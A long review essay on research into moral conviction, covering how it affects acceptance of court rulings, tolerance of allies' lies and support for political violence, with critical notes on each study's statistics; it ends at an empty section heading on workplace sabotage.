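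The estimate of *p* depends on when researchers measure *P*. If they ask people after the decision how fair the procedure was, the answers will probably correlate closely with how fair people think the outcome was. This might be because procedure matters, or because people who are angry about the outcome rate both as less fair, as Mullen and Skitka's work on anger suggests. Ratings collected after the decision therefore tend to make procedure look more important than it is.

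Ratings from before the decision avoid this problem, but they can't reflect anything that happens later, such as a raid. They are also imperfect measures of what people thought at the time. Error in measuring an opinion usually makes its effect look smaller, so a small effect could easily go undetected.

### The reply and what it concedes

Skitka and Mullen (2008), in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, stood by their conclusion and argued that their method of analysis was the better one. They wrote that when people have strong moral convictions about an outcome, how fair they think it is and whether they accept it depend mainly on whether it is morally correct. People's views of the procedure before the decision had "surprisingly little or no effect" on either.

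They also conceded in 2008 that what people think of a procedure before a decision sometimes predicts what they think of it afterwards, even when they have a moral stake in the outcome. This narrows the original claim. Skitka (2002) had found no such connection among people whose positions were under threat. Skitka and Houston (2001) had put the theory in still stronger terms, writing that people will see procedures as fair if these are consistent with their moral mandates and unfair if they are not. That version left very little room for people who think the rules were followed but the decision was wrong, and the 2008 concession allows that such people exist.

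Skitka and Mullen seem to vary the strength of their claim from one publication to the next. In 2006, they wrote that people with moral convictions care *more* about whether the outcome supports their position than about whether the procedure was proper. In a 2008 chapter, published the same year as the reply, Skitka and colleagues wrote that moral priorities shape people's judgments *more* than procedure does. Both are claims that one consideration outweighs another. "Override" is a stronger claim, and the phrase "little or no effect" covers both, since a little effect is not the same as none.

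It is safer to say that moral conviction "outweighs" fair procedure than that it "overrides" it when people judge an outcome and decide whether to accept it, although "override" may not be far wrong. The donation experiment is the best evidence for "override", because the experimenters assigned the procedure themselves and still found that it did not improve people's view of the outcome. But that was one experiment with one mild procedure, and the Elián survey adds little support because the raid changed so much. Napier and Tyler are right that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, but Skitka and Mullen are also right that any effect is probably small, and much smaller than one would expect from research on people with no moral stake.

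"Override" is the wrong word for how moral conviction affects judgments of the procedure. People with moral convictions can tell a fair procedure from an unfair one, and they thought better of the process when they had a say in it. Even "outweigh" may be too strong in some cases, though it fits the Smith experiments, where guilt affected ratings of the procedure more than the choice between a trial and a shooting did.

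Whether moral conviction overrides procedure completely or only outweighs it matters most in extreme cases. If it overrides procedure, a convinced person would accept the right outcome however bad the abuse behind it. If it only outweighs procedure, that person may accept a missed hearing or a heavy-handed raid but still object to torture or a rigged trial. These studies don't establish how severe an abuse must be before convinced people object, because each compared only one or two procedures. Researchers could find out by describing the same morally welcome outcome to many people, making the abuse behind it steadily worse, and recording when those with strong convictions stop calling the outcome fair.

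## Court rulings that offend a moral conviction

The raid on the Miami house changed the procedure halfway through the Elián dispute, so people's earlier opinions of the authorities may have become outdated. The U.S. Supreme Court rarely changes its procedure during a case. The justices read briefs, hear arguments, deliberate in private and publish a ruling in much the same way each time. If someone respects the Court while a case is pending and then rejects its ruling, the most likely reason is the ruling itself.

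### A ruling on assisted suicide

Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle used this in a study of *Gonzales v. Oregon*. Oregon's voters had twice approved a Death with Dignity Act, which lets doctors help terminally ill patients end their lives, and more than 170 people had used it since November 1997. According to the project's federal grant summary on Grantome, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the question of assisted suicide should be settled by the attorney general, under a national standard for controlled substances, or by each state. The Court ruled for Oregon in 2006.

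Assisted suicide is a good subject for this research because Americans disagree about whether it is a moral question. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 35 percent of Americans think it is morally wrong, 34 percent think it is morally acceptable, and 29 percent say it is not a moral issue.

The researchers planned to survey a national sample, with extra respondents from Oregon, before and after the ruling. According to the 2021 review by Skitka and colleagues, they found that the strength of people's moral conviction about assisted suicide best predicted whether they thought the ruling fair and accepted it, better than how legitimate and fair they had thought the Court beforehand. Opponents of assisted suicide with strong moral convictions considered the ruling unfair and not binding, however much they had respected the Court, and supporters with strong convictions took the opposite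 view.

The Court had ruled only on who gets to decide about assisted suicide, not on whether it is right. Someone could think it is murder and still agree that an attorney general should not be able to stop it through the drug laws, or want it legal everywhere and still think the Court had misread the statute. The results suggest that few people with strong convictions reasoned this way. Still, the respondents risked nothing by calling the ruling nonbinding, since it did not order them to do anything and they had no chance to disobey it.

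Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral and religious convictions*, report that the ruling also changed how legitimate people thought the Court was. People with stronger moral convictions in favor of legal assisted suicide thought the Court more legitimate after the ruling than before, while people morally opposed to it thought the Court less legitimate. Someone who is certain that assisted suicide is wrong may reasonably conclude, after seeing the Court permit it, that the Court is worse than they had supposed. But legitimacy is meant to help an authority most when people dislike its decisions, and it cannot do so if each disliked decision reduces it.

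Legitimacy does seem to increase acceptance among the public as a whole. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose*, ran an experiment within a national survey and found that an institution's legitimacy makes people more willing to accept a policy they object to. The effect was stronger for the Supreme Court than for Congress. This is compatible with the Oregon result, because most people have no strong moral conviction about most rulings, and an average over the whole public can hide a minority for whom the Court's legitimacy makes little difference.

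### Religious objectors and trust in the Court

Moral conviction about assisted suicide seems to be distinct from religious conviction, even though many opponents object on religious grounds. The survey asked people how far their view of assisted suicide reflected their moral beliefs and how far it reflected their religious beliefs, and the two answers correlated at only 0.32. At that level, about 60 percent of people with above-average moral conviction would also be above average in religious conviction, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Skitka and colleagues later compared moral and religious conviction in 19 studies with 12,284 participants and 30 issues, and concluded that they are different things.

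In the Oregon case, moral and religious convictions had different effects. People with strong religious convictions about assisted suicide opposed the ruling, but their opinion of the Court's legitimacy did not change. Strongly disliking a decision is therefore not enough to turn people against the court that made it. Skitka's explanation is that religious belief, unlike moral conviction, usually involves accepting guidance from an authority.

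Daniel Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka found the same contrast when they asked a nationally representative sample of 727 adults whether they trusted the Supreme Court to make the right decision about assisted suicide. People with stronger moral conviction trusted the Court less (a standardized coefficient of −0.10), and people with stronger religious faith trusted it more (0.11). The analysis controlled for age, education, gender, income, which side people took, and how strongly they took it.

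Both effects are small. A coefficient of −0.10 means that a person one standard deviation above average in moral conviction would be about a tenth of a standard deviation below average in trust. But Wisneski and his colleagues also found this distrust in the Elián data, where people with stronger moral convictions had less trust in the attorney general's office before it had acted. They also timed the answers and found that people with stronger convictions answered faster. The researchers took this as a sign of gut feeling instead of careful thought, but someone who thought the matter through years ago would answer quickly too.

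Distrust of a court can also prove justified. In 2006, Californian groups opposed to same-sex marriage told their supporters not to trust the courts, even though an appeals court had just upheld the state's law against it. Two years later, the California Supreme Court struck that law down. Anyone who cares a great deal about one outcome and has no reason to think the judges share their view is right to be nervous.

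### Same-sex marriage and abortion

Hanson, Skitka and Wisneski repeated the Oregon study around the Supreme Court's ruling that states could not prohibit same-sex marriage. The 2021 review by Skitka and colleagues describes this as a successful replication, but cites only a presentation at a 2016 conference. The repeated result is encouraging, but much the same research group carried out both studies, and the more conservative side lost both cases. Studying a ruling that offended liberals would be a useful check.

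The Court made such a ruling in 2022, when it ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs*. Gibson notes in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger* that researchers had long believed unpopular decisions do the Court little harm, and that *Dobbs* was different. In another paper, Gibson writes that *Dobbs* may have damaged the Court's legitimacy more than any other ruling on record. One would expect this if moral conviction matters, since so many Americans see abortion in moral terms. But *Dobbs* also took away a right that people had relied on for half a century, which might have angered them whether or not they saw abortion as a moral issue.

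Researchers cannot control how the Supreme Court rules, but they can randomize which ruling people are told about. *Institutional hybridity and policy-motivated reasoning structure public evaluations of the Supreme Court* describes an experiment from May 2018, before the Court ruled on whether a baker could refuse to serve a gay couple. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans for their views on that issue and on the political use of union dues. They then told some of them about a decision in one of the two cases, choosing at random whether it was one the person agreed with. Adding the standard questions about moral conviction to an experiment like this would show whether losing on a moral issue harms the Court more than losing on any other issue a person cares about.

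### A borrowed pen

The evidence so far consists of opinions about courts. Mullen and Nadler tested whether a verdict that offends a moral conviction also changes how people behave, and in particular whether it makes them more likely to break rules unrelated to the verdict. They called this effect moral spillover. Nadler had already found that people who thought a law unjust said they would be more willing to break other laws, for instance by committing petty theft, and the new experiment gave people an actual opportunity to steal.

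A week beforehand, 137 students filled in a questionnaire about abortion. Mullen and Nadler classed students as having a pro-choice moral mandate if they supported legal abortion at least moderately and scored at or near the top of the moral conviction scale. They left out the 20 students with a pro-life mandate because the campus had too few to fill the experimental groups. They also excluded two students who misremembered the verdict, which left 115.

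The students read a newspaper article about a doctor on trial for an unlawful late-term abortion. In some versions the trial was proper. In others the prosecutor broke a gag order to disparage the doctor in the press, opponents of the doctor's position on abortion packed the jury, and the judge did not let the doctor make a closing statement. The jury either convicted or acquitted the doctor.

On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated the fairness of the proper trial 0.72 and that of the improper trial −1.29. But whether the trial was proper had no detectable effect on how fair they thought the verdict was or how willing they were to accept it. Students with a pro-choice mandate rated their willingness to accept an acquittal at 2.07 on average and a conviction at −0.58. Among the other students, the averages were 0.74 and 0.21, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

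After two unrelated studies, the experimenters asked everyone to put the envelopes in one box and the pens in another. They had numbered the pens in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could tell who had kept one. Mullen and Nadler report the share of each group that kept a pen, and their test statistics imply the following numbers of people.

| | Doctor convicted | Doctor acquitted |
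|---|---|---|
| Students with a pro-choice mandate | 3 of 12 (25%) | 0 of 28 (0%) |
| Students with no mandate | 1 of 28 (4%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |

Mullen and Nadler offer several possible explanations and do not choose between them. One is a loss of legitimacy. When a court reaches a verdict people are sure is wrong, they may conclude that the system is unjust, and following rules in general may seem less important. Another is that reading about one wrong makes wrongdoing seem common and therefore more acceptable. A third is that it prompts people to behave badly without their noticing, though researchers have since had trouble repeating some well-known experiments on unconscious prompting of this kind. Mullen and Nadler did not measure how legitimate the students thought the courts or the experimenters were, so the idea that lost legitimacy led to the thefts remains a guess. Anger, which seems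 to explain why people with moral mandates call a disliked decision unfair, did not predict who took a pen.

### Eleven missing pens

The finding depends on eleven stolen pens, and the part that people usually cite on only three of them. If one of those three students had remembered to return the pen, the comparison after a conviction would have been 2 of 12 against 1 of 28, which could easily be chance. Even with all three, an exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test Mullen and Nadler used, gives a probability of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison after an acquittal is slightly stronger (about 0.04), but there the students with a mandate stole less often. The absence of any link with anger also means little, since eleven thefts are too few to reveal one.

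Students with a moral mandate did not steal more overall. They took 3 pens out of 40, while the others took 8 out of 75. The two groups differed in how their behavior varied with the verdict, and part of that difference comes from the students without a mandate, who took more pens when the doctor went free. Moral spillover does not explain why they did, and it was probably chance.

The experiment also lacks the usual control for attitude strength. The group without a mandate contained everyone else who was not strongly pro-life, including people with only mild views on abortion. The two groups therefore differed in how strongly they felt as well as in how far they saw abortion as a moral issue, and either difference could explain the result. Some of the eleven may also have walked out with the pen absent-mindedly, perhaps because the verdict had upset them.

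In a second experiment, Mullen and Nadler tested a different kind of dishonesty on adults they recruited online. Some wrote about a time when someone else's immoral act had angered them, some about a time when being unable to get something done had angered them, and the rest about a typical Tuesday. Everyone then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn up to two dollars more in a trivia game. If everyone were honest, about half would report tails. In fact, 76 percent did so after recalling an immoral act, 63 percent after recalling a frustration and 60 percent after describing a Tuesday.

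Mullen and Nadler point out that only the first figure differs significantly from 50 percent. But to show that recalling an immoral act causes cheating, they needed that figure to differ from the other two, and with 25 to 43 people in each group, it does not do so reliably. Judging by the published percentages, a gap as large as the one between the immoral-act and Tuesday groups would arise by chance about one time in five. The experiment also did not measure moral conviction, and the immoral acts people recalled need not have involved an authority. It therefore lends only weak support to the first experiment.

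*Moral spillovers* opens with the riots that followed the Rodney King verdict in 1992 and left 50 people dead. Mullen and Nadler suggest only that outrage at the verdict may have been one cause among many, but keeping a pen, as people did in the experiment, is far less serious than rioting. It carries no risk and hurts nobody. It also doesn't help the convicted doctor or the cause of abortion rights, so it was not an illegitimate means to a moral end. At most, the experiment shows that an offensive verdict can make people a little careless about rules in general. Testing whether they would break a serious rule to reverse the verdict would require an experiment in which breaking the rule helped to reverse it.

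The review by Skitka and colleagues, published thirteen years after the pen experiment, cites that experiment but no replication of it. The plan for the Oregon project included questions about willingness to obey both related and unrelated laws, but Skitka's later accounts of the project deal with fairness, acceptance, trust and legitimacy.

Recent research on punishment has returned to this idea. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) notes that psychologists have paid little attention to whether moral objections to one law spread to others. It reports that people who see an authority punish an act they think was right become less willing to obey that authority's other laws. *The Limits of Legitimacy*, a preprint on the same question, presents four experiments and finds that whether people agree with the offender predicts deterrence better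 than how legitimate they think the punisher is. These results support Mullen and Nadler's general idea, but willingness to obey the law is again an attitude, and the studies did not require anyone to break a law.

### Refusing to go along

People who judge an authority by whether it does right should also be less willing to obey when it orders them to do wrong. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had a scientist instruct ordinary people to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many obeyed to the end, and Milgram concluded that few people can resist an authority who tells them to violate basic moral standards. Skitka and colleagues object that he never asked participants whether they saw the situation in moral terms. Some may have thought they were just following instructions in somebody else's laboratory. If so, the experiments show little about how people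 behave when they know that one of their own convictions is at stake. The experiments also do not show that a conviction would have stopped anyone.

There is better evidence about pressure from other people. Nicholas Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka ran the group discussion about torture in which students with stronger moral convictions gave way less, and the result held when they controlled for several measures of attitude strength. Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues found that people keep to their moral position even when that means acting on it in public. Skitka and colleagues explain that people usually conform because they fear ridicule or exclusion, or because they are unsure of the right answer. People with a moral conviction are less afraid of being excluded or ridiculed because they would rather keep their distance from those who disagree with them, and they have little doubt about the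 right answer.

Questions about moral conviction measure how strongly people connect a view with right and wrong, not whether the view is good. A student who keeps opposing torture when everyone else in the discussion seems to favor it is easy to admire, but a student who is just as sure that torture is a duty would presumably be just as hard to persuade.

The same goes for rejecting a court. In 1857 the Supreme Court held in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans could not be citizens. If Skitka had surveyed abolitionists before and after the ruling, many would surely have called it unfair and not binding, and thought less of the Court, no matter how correctly the justices had followed procedure. Their answers would have looked just like those of the moral opponents of assisted suicide in 2006. Hardly anyone today would say the abolitionists should have deferred to the Court.

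Rejecting an authority can prevent harm or lead to it. One person may refuse an order to hurt somebody, which keeps to a constraint, while another may hurt somebody because they no longer care that a court has forbidden it. Independence from peers is similarly unpredictable within a protest movement. A campaigner who does not follow the majority may resist friends who have begun to talk about violence, or ignore friends who have voted to stay peaceful.

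## Lying for a cause one believes in

Many campaigners will at some point learn that an ally has made something up. In 2012 the performer Mike Daisey told listeners of the radio show *This American Life* that at Foxconn, which makes Apple's products in China, he had seen armed guards at the gate, workers as young as 12, and people whose hands shook from exposure to nerve poisons. The producers later discovered that he had invented several details. When the host confronted him, Daisey would not admit that he had lied, and insisted that his account was justified because it made people care about the workers.

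Allison Mueller and Linda Skitka staged a similar scandal to test whether people who share a speaker's cause accept this kind of defense. They expected people to excuse an ally's lies more readily the more they saw the issue in moral terms. They published the results as *Liars, Damned Liars, and Zealots* (2018).

### A monologue that failed a fact-check

Mueller and Skitka describe the experiment in *Transgressive Advocacy*, an article for Science Trends. Participants read a monologue in favor of federal funding for Planned Parenthood, an organization that provides contraception, abortions and other reproductive health care. They believed it had aired on public radio and thousands of people had downloaded it. Mueller and Skitka then told some participants, chosen at random, that several fact-checking organizations had found the monologue true, and told the rest that these organizations had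 found it false. Everyone rated how justified the speaker had been in delivering it and judged the speaker's moral character.

Supporters of the funding were more accepting of the false monologue if they saw the issue as moral. People who opposed the funding were harsher on the speaker, even when the monologue was true. Mueller and Skitka's article and their university's announcement, UIC Today's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, give the direction of these effects but not their size.

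Participants answered the questions on moral conviction before the monologue, according to Mueller and Skitka, but after the ratings, according to the university. The order matters because someone who has just excused a liar might then call the issue a moral one to justify doing so. The speaker also took the same side in every version, so the experiment can't show whether opponents of abortion would be as forgiving of a lie told for their cause.

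A more serious problem is that people may rate an ally highly without caring any less about lying. Suppose that supporters with strong moral convictions rate a truthful speaker 6 and a lying one 4, while lukewarm supporters rate them 5 and 3. The first group is more accepting of the liar, but lying lowers the speaker's rating by two points in both groups. If moral conviction made people care less about honesty, the drop would be smaller among those with strong convictions, and it is unclear from the published summaries whether it was. Opponents condemned even a truthful speaker, which suggests that participants were partly rating the cause. The wording of the question may have encouraged this, since someone could think the speaker was justified in defending Planned Parenthood and still wish the speaker had told the truth.

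### Disbelief, excuse and approval

People who go easy on an ally after a fact-check may not believe the ally lied, may excuse the lie, or may think the ally was right to lie. Those who don't believe the ally lied have not accepted an illegitimate means.

Mueller and Skitka's experiment cannot rule out that participants doubted the speaker had lied. Participants were told that fact-checkers had found the monologue false, but they could distrust the fact-checkers or assume that the speaker had made an honest mistake. Moral conviction may make both more likely. In *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of psychology and neuroscience research, Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) write that people who see an issue in strongly moral terms become unwilling to look for information that might correct them.

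In *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, Galak and Critcher (2022) measured disbelief in a claim separately from how justifiable people found making it. They showed Americans a realistic newspaper page reporting that Steve Wooley, a fictitious state legislator, had made a false claim about a policy such as the minimum wage. The page described him as a Democrat or a Republican at random. Participants rated, from −3 to +3, how likely the claim was to be true and how likely Wooley was to believe it. They then rated how justifiable it was for him to make the claim, regardless of their first two answers.

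People were more likely to believe a claim from a politician on their own side, and to think that the politician believed it. These two beliefs explained much of their leniency, but not all of it. Galak and Critcher pooled their first four experiments, with 1,839 participants, and statistically adjusted for both beliefs. After this adjustment, conservatives rated a Republican's false claim −0.13 and liberals rated it −0.94. Liberals rated a Democrat's false claim −0.22 and conservatives rated it −0.75.

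In the experiments that asked about both excuses, 4,925 people read about a false claim on policy. Only 692 (14 percent) thought both that the claim was probably false and that the politician probably knew it. So most people who are lenient toward a politician after a fact-check are not knowingly excusing a lie. But those 692 still judged politicians on their own side more leniently, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, so some people excuse what they recognize as lying.

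There is less evidence that people outright approve of such falsehoods. Without the statistical adjustment, people on average rated their own side's false claims as only slightly more justifiable than not. Galak and Critcher conclude that shared politics does more to make people reluctant to condemn a falsehood than to make them approve of it.

*When Truth Trumps Facts* (Kim, Hahl and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to finding approval. In online surveys during and after Donald Trump's first term, American voters from both parties explicitly justified, on moral grounds, statements that flagrantly disregarded the facts. Voters can accept such statements for expressing a deeper truth about their grievances, according to MIT Sloan's *US voters exhibit 'flexible morals' when confronting misinformation*. Another account of the research, University of Colorado Boulder's *Voters view facts as flexible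 when it comes to political misinformation* (2025), says that people distinguish between what is factual and what is true.

The voters Kim and his colleagues studied were not simply mistaken about the facts, which suggests that disbelief is not the whole explanation. However, a voter who calls a statement false in its details but true in essence approves of its message and may not think of it as deception. Daisey's listeners differed because they believed his details were real.

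### Loyalty or a higher end

Mueller and Skitka think that people excuse an ally's lie because they see it as an acceptable, and perhaps necessary, means to a moral end. If so, a lie that works should be easier to excuse than one that achieves nothing. Galak and Critcher found no support for this. Helping to pass a law or win an election did not seem to be the reason people excused false claims about policy. In another experiment, a man named Wooley spread false information that could keep his opponents' supporters from voting, and his own side was just as lenient whether or not voters saw it in time.

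Galak and Critcher think the explanation is loyalty. Someone who distorts the facts to advance the party's program shows the party can rely on them, and fellow supporters take this as a sign of good character. Hostility to opponents may also contribute. Decety and his colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to accept dishonesty toward a politician from the other party than toward someone in everyday life, especially if they strongly disliked that party.

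Moral conviction may still play a part. Galak and Critcher did not measure it, but they suggest that the leniency they found might be stronger on issues people see in moral terms. People with a moral conviction may also care little whether a lie works. In the campus disputes that Scott Morgan studied, obligation rather than expected success explained why such people were willing to act. They might likewise judge a fellow campaigner by whether that person stood up for the cause.

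### The price of lying to one's own side

Mueller and Skitka report that all their respondents valued honesty, which includes those with the strongest moral convictions. The finding is limited, because people can value honesty in general but give it little weight in a particular case. Still, it suggests that moral conviction outweighs people's concern for honesty without eliminating it, much as it seems to outweigh their concern for fair procedure.

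Galak and Critcher's last experiment suggests that people do judge a politician on their own side more harshly for making a false statement, but only about half as much as his opponents do. The 1,090 participants read that the politician, Wooley, had tweeted either a true or a false statement about guns and crime. They then estimated how likely he was to do various good and bad things in everyday life, such as returning extra change to a cashier or lying on a tax return. The published coefficients imply that making a false statement lowered his score by about 14 percentage points among people on the other side and about 7 points among people on his own.

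The subject of the lie also matters. Galak and Critcher compared false claims about policy, false stories about the politician's own past, and a false tweet on election day. The tweet warned of four-hour lines at polling places in an area that favored the other party, and said that anyone not already in line would be too late to vote. The table shows how much more justifiable, on a seven-point scale, people found each falsehood when it came from their own side. The figures are calculated from the published coefficients and adjust for differences in whether people believed the claim.

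| Experiment | Subject of the falsehood | Leniency toward one's own side |
|---|---|---|
| 746 people | Gun control or affirmative action | 0.8 |
| 746 people | The politician's own past | 0.2 (not significant) |
| 3,781 people | Guns and crime | 0.7 |
| 3,781 people | Lines at polling places | 0.3 |

People were much less tolerant of a lie by their own politicians when it served only the politician's image or could make other people lose their vote. In another study of the false tweet, people on Wooley's side also tended to deny that he had meant to keep anyone from voting. They seem to have been more willing to persuade themselves that election interference had not happened than to excuse it.

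These limits are hard to reconcile with the 2021 review by Skitka and colleagues, which cites Mueller's experiment as part of its evidence that people tolerate nearly any means to a moral end. When the university announced the experiment, Skitka drew a narrower conclusion, saying that people are uncomfortable excusing "heinous crimes" committed for a moral end but seem "comparatively tolerant of norm violations like lying". Her narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. Conviction can plausibly excuse lying because lying is common and often does no visible harm. How people react to an ally's lie is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to an ally's violence.

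### From excusing a lie to telling one

Excusing someone else's lie carries no risk, whereas a person who lies has to choose to deceive, may be found out, and has to live with having done it. In anonymous games that pay people more for misreporting a die roll, participants typically pass up most of the money they could get by lying. But many people who say that lying is always wrong still lie in daily life, so people's stated principles don't reliably predict whether they will lie.

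An advocate who expects supporters to forgive a lie has less to lose by telling one. Mueller warns that politicians may be able to act corruptly without damaging their image among supporters. But voters can also disapprove of a lie and still prefer the candidate who told it to the opponent.

Sharing somebody else's falsehood falls between excusing a lie and telling one. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* reports experiments on how willing people are to share partisan news. The first three used only true news. People who scored one standard deviation higher on how moral they considered an issue were 0.14 to 0.19 standard deviations more willing to share stories about it. Decety and his colleagues write that people are more likely to share articles on highly moralized issues even when the information is false.

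Sharing a false story is lying only if the person knows it is false. Galak and Critcher cite work by Gordon Pennycook and others suggesting that few people want to spread misinformation knowingly, but that many don't stop to ask whether a story is accurate. Moral conviction could thus lead a campaigner to spread many falsehoods without deciding to deceive anyone.

The evidence on deliberate lying is indirect. Galak and Critcher describe an experiment by Hildreth and Anderson in which groups competed for money and the researchers stressed the importance of loyalty. Participants who lied to benefit their group considered themselves moral, but outside observers judged them less favorably. The undergraduates who withheld evidence while prosecuting an invented murder were deceiving a court to get a guilty verdict. However, the experimenters varied the seriousness of the crime, not how strongly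 the students felt that punishing it was a moral duty. None of these researchers measured people's moral conviction about a cause and then gave them a chance to lie for it.

The purpose of a lie probably matters too. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) notes that people tend to deceive, and to justify deception, when they think it prevents harm. That research mostly concerns single lies, such as one that spares a person's feelings. Campaigners often think they are preventing far more harm, which would give them a stronger reason to lie, but they also need the public to keep believing them.

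## Support for violence in protests and politics

Violence injures and kills people, so if moral conviction makes people accept it, conviction is much more dangerous than the research on lying suggests. Researchers cannot stage a violent protest in a laboratory, so most of their evidence comes from asking people what they think of others' violence or whether they would use it themselves. Few people say they support violence, so a study can find that moral conviction increases support for it even though most participants with strong convictions still oppose it.

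### How many people endorse violence

In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) report surveying 10,407 people in 40 countries in early 2023. All participants supported a particular group, usually the governing party but in some countries a religion (Islam or Hinduism). Six questions measured radical intentions, such as physically attacking people who ridicule or oppose the group. Answers averaged 2.13 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), compared with 3.43 for similar questions about peaceful action, such as joining a demonstration.

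The answers about violence also varied a good deal (the standard deviation was 1.73). Since nobody can score below 1, this means that most people answered near the bottom of the scale and a minority answered much higher. Some of that minority may have answered carelessly. If 2 percent of the public supports political violence and 10 percent of the people taking a yes-or-no survey answer at random, the survey will report about 7 percent support, because half of the random answers will be yes.

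*Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood et al., 2022) reports four survey experiments with 4,904 people. Earlier estimates of support for partisan violence had a median of 18.5 percent. After Westwood and his colleagues accounted for vague questions and inattentive respondents, their own median estimate was 2.9 percent. They also found that inattentive respondents made the links between support for violence and other traits look about four times as strong as they were. This matters because most of the evidence on moral conviction and violence consists of such links.

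Vague questions inflate estimates of support for violence because "violence" can mean anything from a shove to a murder. *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence* (Nussio, 2023) describes a survey of 2,183 Mexico City residents in which 71 percent agreed with what people there call lynching. In Mexico the word usually refers to a group of civilians beating up a thief, so the result does not show mass approval of murder. About 10 percent said they had taken part in at least a mild version of lynching.

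### Photographs of violent protests

In *The Dark Side of Morality*, Workman, Yoder and Decety (2020) scanned people's brains to look for the effect of moral conviction. They recruited 41 adults in Chicago but analyzed only 32, all liberals. They excluded seven moderates and conservatives, who were too few to compare with the rest, and two people who moved their heads too much in the scanner. Before the scan, participants gave their views on 30 political issues and rated how far each view reflected their core moral beliefs.

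In the scanner, participants looked at photographs of violent protests with any banners or slogans removed. Before most of the photographs, a caption named a political issue, and a thumbs up or thumbs down showed whether the protesters supposedly supported or opposed it. The researchers matched photographs to captions at random, so any photograph could seem to show people fighting for the participant's cause or against it. According to UChicago News, the violence consisted of assaults on people and did not include property damage. Participants rated how appropriate the violence was on a seven-point scale.

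When participants had a stronger moral conviction about an issue, their ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, was more active when they saw violence for their own side than for the other side. Their amygdala, which helps process threats and harm to others, also responded less to their own side's violence than it did in people with weaker convictions. Decety told UChicago News that it was "almost as if the violence was a 'valuable' thing".

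The participants' own ratings support this idea much less. People with stronger moral convictions on their own side's issues did not rate their side's violence as significantly more appropriate (correlation 0.12, p = 0.52). With only 32 people, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A graph in the paper shows people with the strongest convictions as the most tolerant of violence for their cause and the least tolerant of violence against it, but the results include no significance test for this pattern.

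Brain activity is also weak evidence of what a person approves of. Decety and colleagues note in their 2025 review that the brain has no separate system for moral values and uses the same regions to track all rewards. A participant who cares about abortion rights may simply have been pleased to see a caption about people defending them. Early in their paper, Workman and colleagues say that such activity might reflect the value people place on their goals or on the use of violence to reach them. Yet they conclude that moral conviction may override people's natural aversion to harming others. Like the students who read about a vigilante killing, the participants were judging something that other people had already done.

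The study also tested whether moral conviction weakens self-restraint. If it does, people with strong convictions should have shown less activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps people apply social rules, such as the rule against violence. The researchers found no sign of this, though their sample was small.

### Moral language and arrests in Baltimore

Protests broke out in Baltimore in April 2015 over the death of Freddie Gray, a young Black man who had been injured in police custody. Some turned violent. Mooijman, Hoover and their colleagues (2018) collected 18 million tweets posted around that time in cities with protests over his death. Trained coders labeled 4,800 tweets as moral or not, and the researchers used these to train a neural network that labeled the rest.

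The tweets covered 27 days, of which four had violent protests, 11 had peaceful ones and 12 had none. People posted 1.88 times as many moral tweets on the violent days as on days without protests, and there was no clear increase on the peaceful days. People express outrage about a riot once it has begun, so this does not show that moral feeling led to violence.

The researchers therefore looked at the order of events hour by hour. They had no hourly record of violence, so they used arrests in the Baltimore area instead. They tested for Granger causality, which means that the past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. The number of moral tweets helped predict later arrests. There was weaker evidence that the number of arrests also helped predict later moral tweets. An increase of one standard deviation in moral tweets over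 four hours was associated with about 27 percent more arrests in the next hour.

Granger causality is much weaker than ordinary causation. A video of police beating someone might make people tweet within minutes and fight the police that evening. The tweets would then predict the arrests without having caused them. The number of arrests also depends on police decisions, and many of the people tweeting were in other cities and may never have attended a protest. Four violent days in one city are very little to generalize from, and Mooijman and Hoover call the results suggestive.

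It is also unclear how well the tweets measure moral conviction. The coders looked for moral content, such as references to fairness or harm, but people can call a killing unjust because everyone else online is doing so, and those with deep convictions may never tweet.

### Believing that others agree

The same researchers ran three experiments in which they asked people directly about their moral convictions. The experiments concerned the August 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where far-right protesters and counter-protesters clashed over the removal of Confederate monuments. The violence led to the death of Heather Heyer, whom *Quantifying social media predictors of violence* describes as a peaceful protester.

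In the first experiment, 275 people rated how much they saw protesting against the far right as a moral issue, and then how acceptable they found violence against far-right protesters. Those who saw the protest in more moral terms found violence more acceptable, and their political orientation did not explain the difference. But the average rating was only 2.74 on a seven-point scale. The published figures imply that people with the highest possible moral conviction would average about 3.1, still on the side of rejecting violence.

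In the second experiment, the researchers told some of the 201 participants that most Americans shared their moral values on the protest, and told the others that few did. Moral conviction was linked to acceptance of violence only among those who believed that most people agreed with them. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but it was clearer when the researchers repeated the experiment with 289 people (p = 0.001). In both experiments, the figures imply an average of about 4.3, slightly above the midpoint of the scale, for people who had the highest possible moral conviction and thought that most Americans agreed.

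This result is surprising because people with strong moral convictions usually resist peer influence, as in the group discussion about torture. Perhaps they can keep a belief without support but need support before they will endorse hurting someone for it. If so, a campaigner who feels alone may be as convinced as one in a large movement but less willing to excuse violence. Campaigners who spend their time online among people who agree with them may also overestimate how many others share their views.

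The third experiment suggests that attitude certainty explains part of this effect. People with strong moral convictions were more certain of their attitude to the protest if they thought others agreed, and people who were more certain found violence more acceptable. However, certainty is part of attitude strength, and the experiments did not control for how important the issue was to people or how extreme their views were. Part of the apparent effect of moral conviction may therefore come from strong attitudes in general.

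### Sabotage against unfair employers

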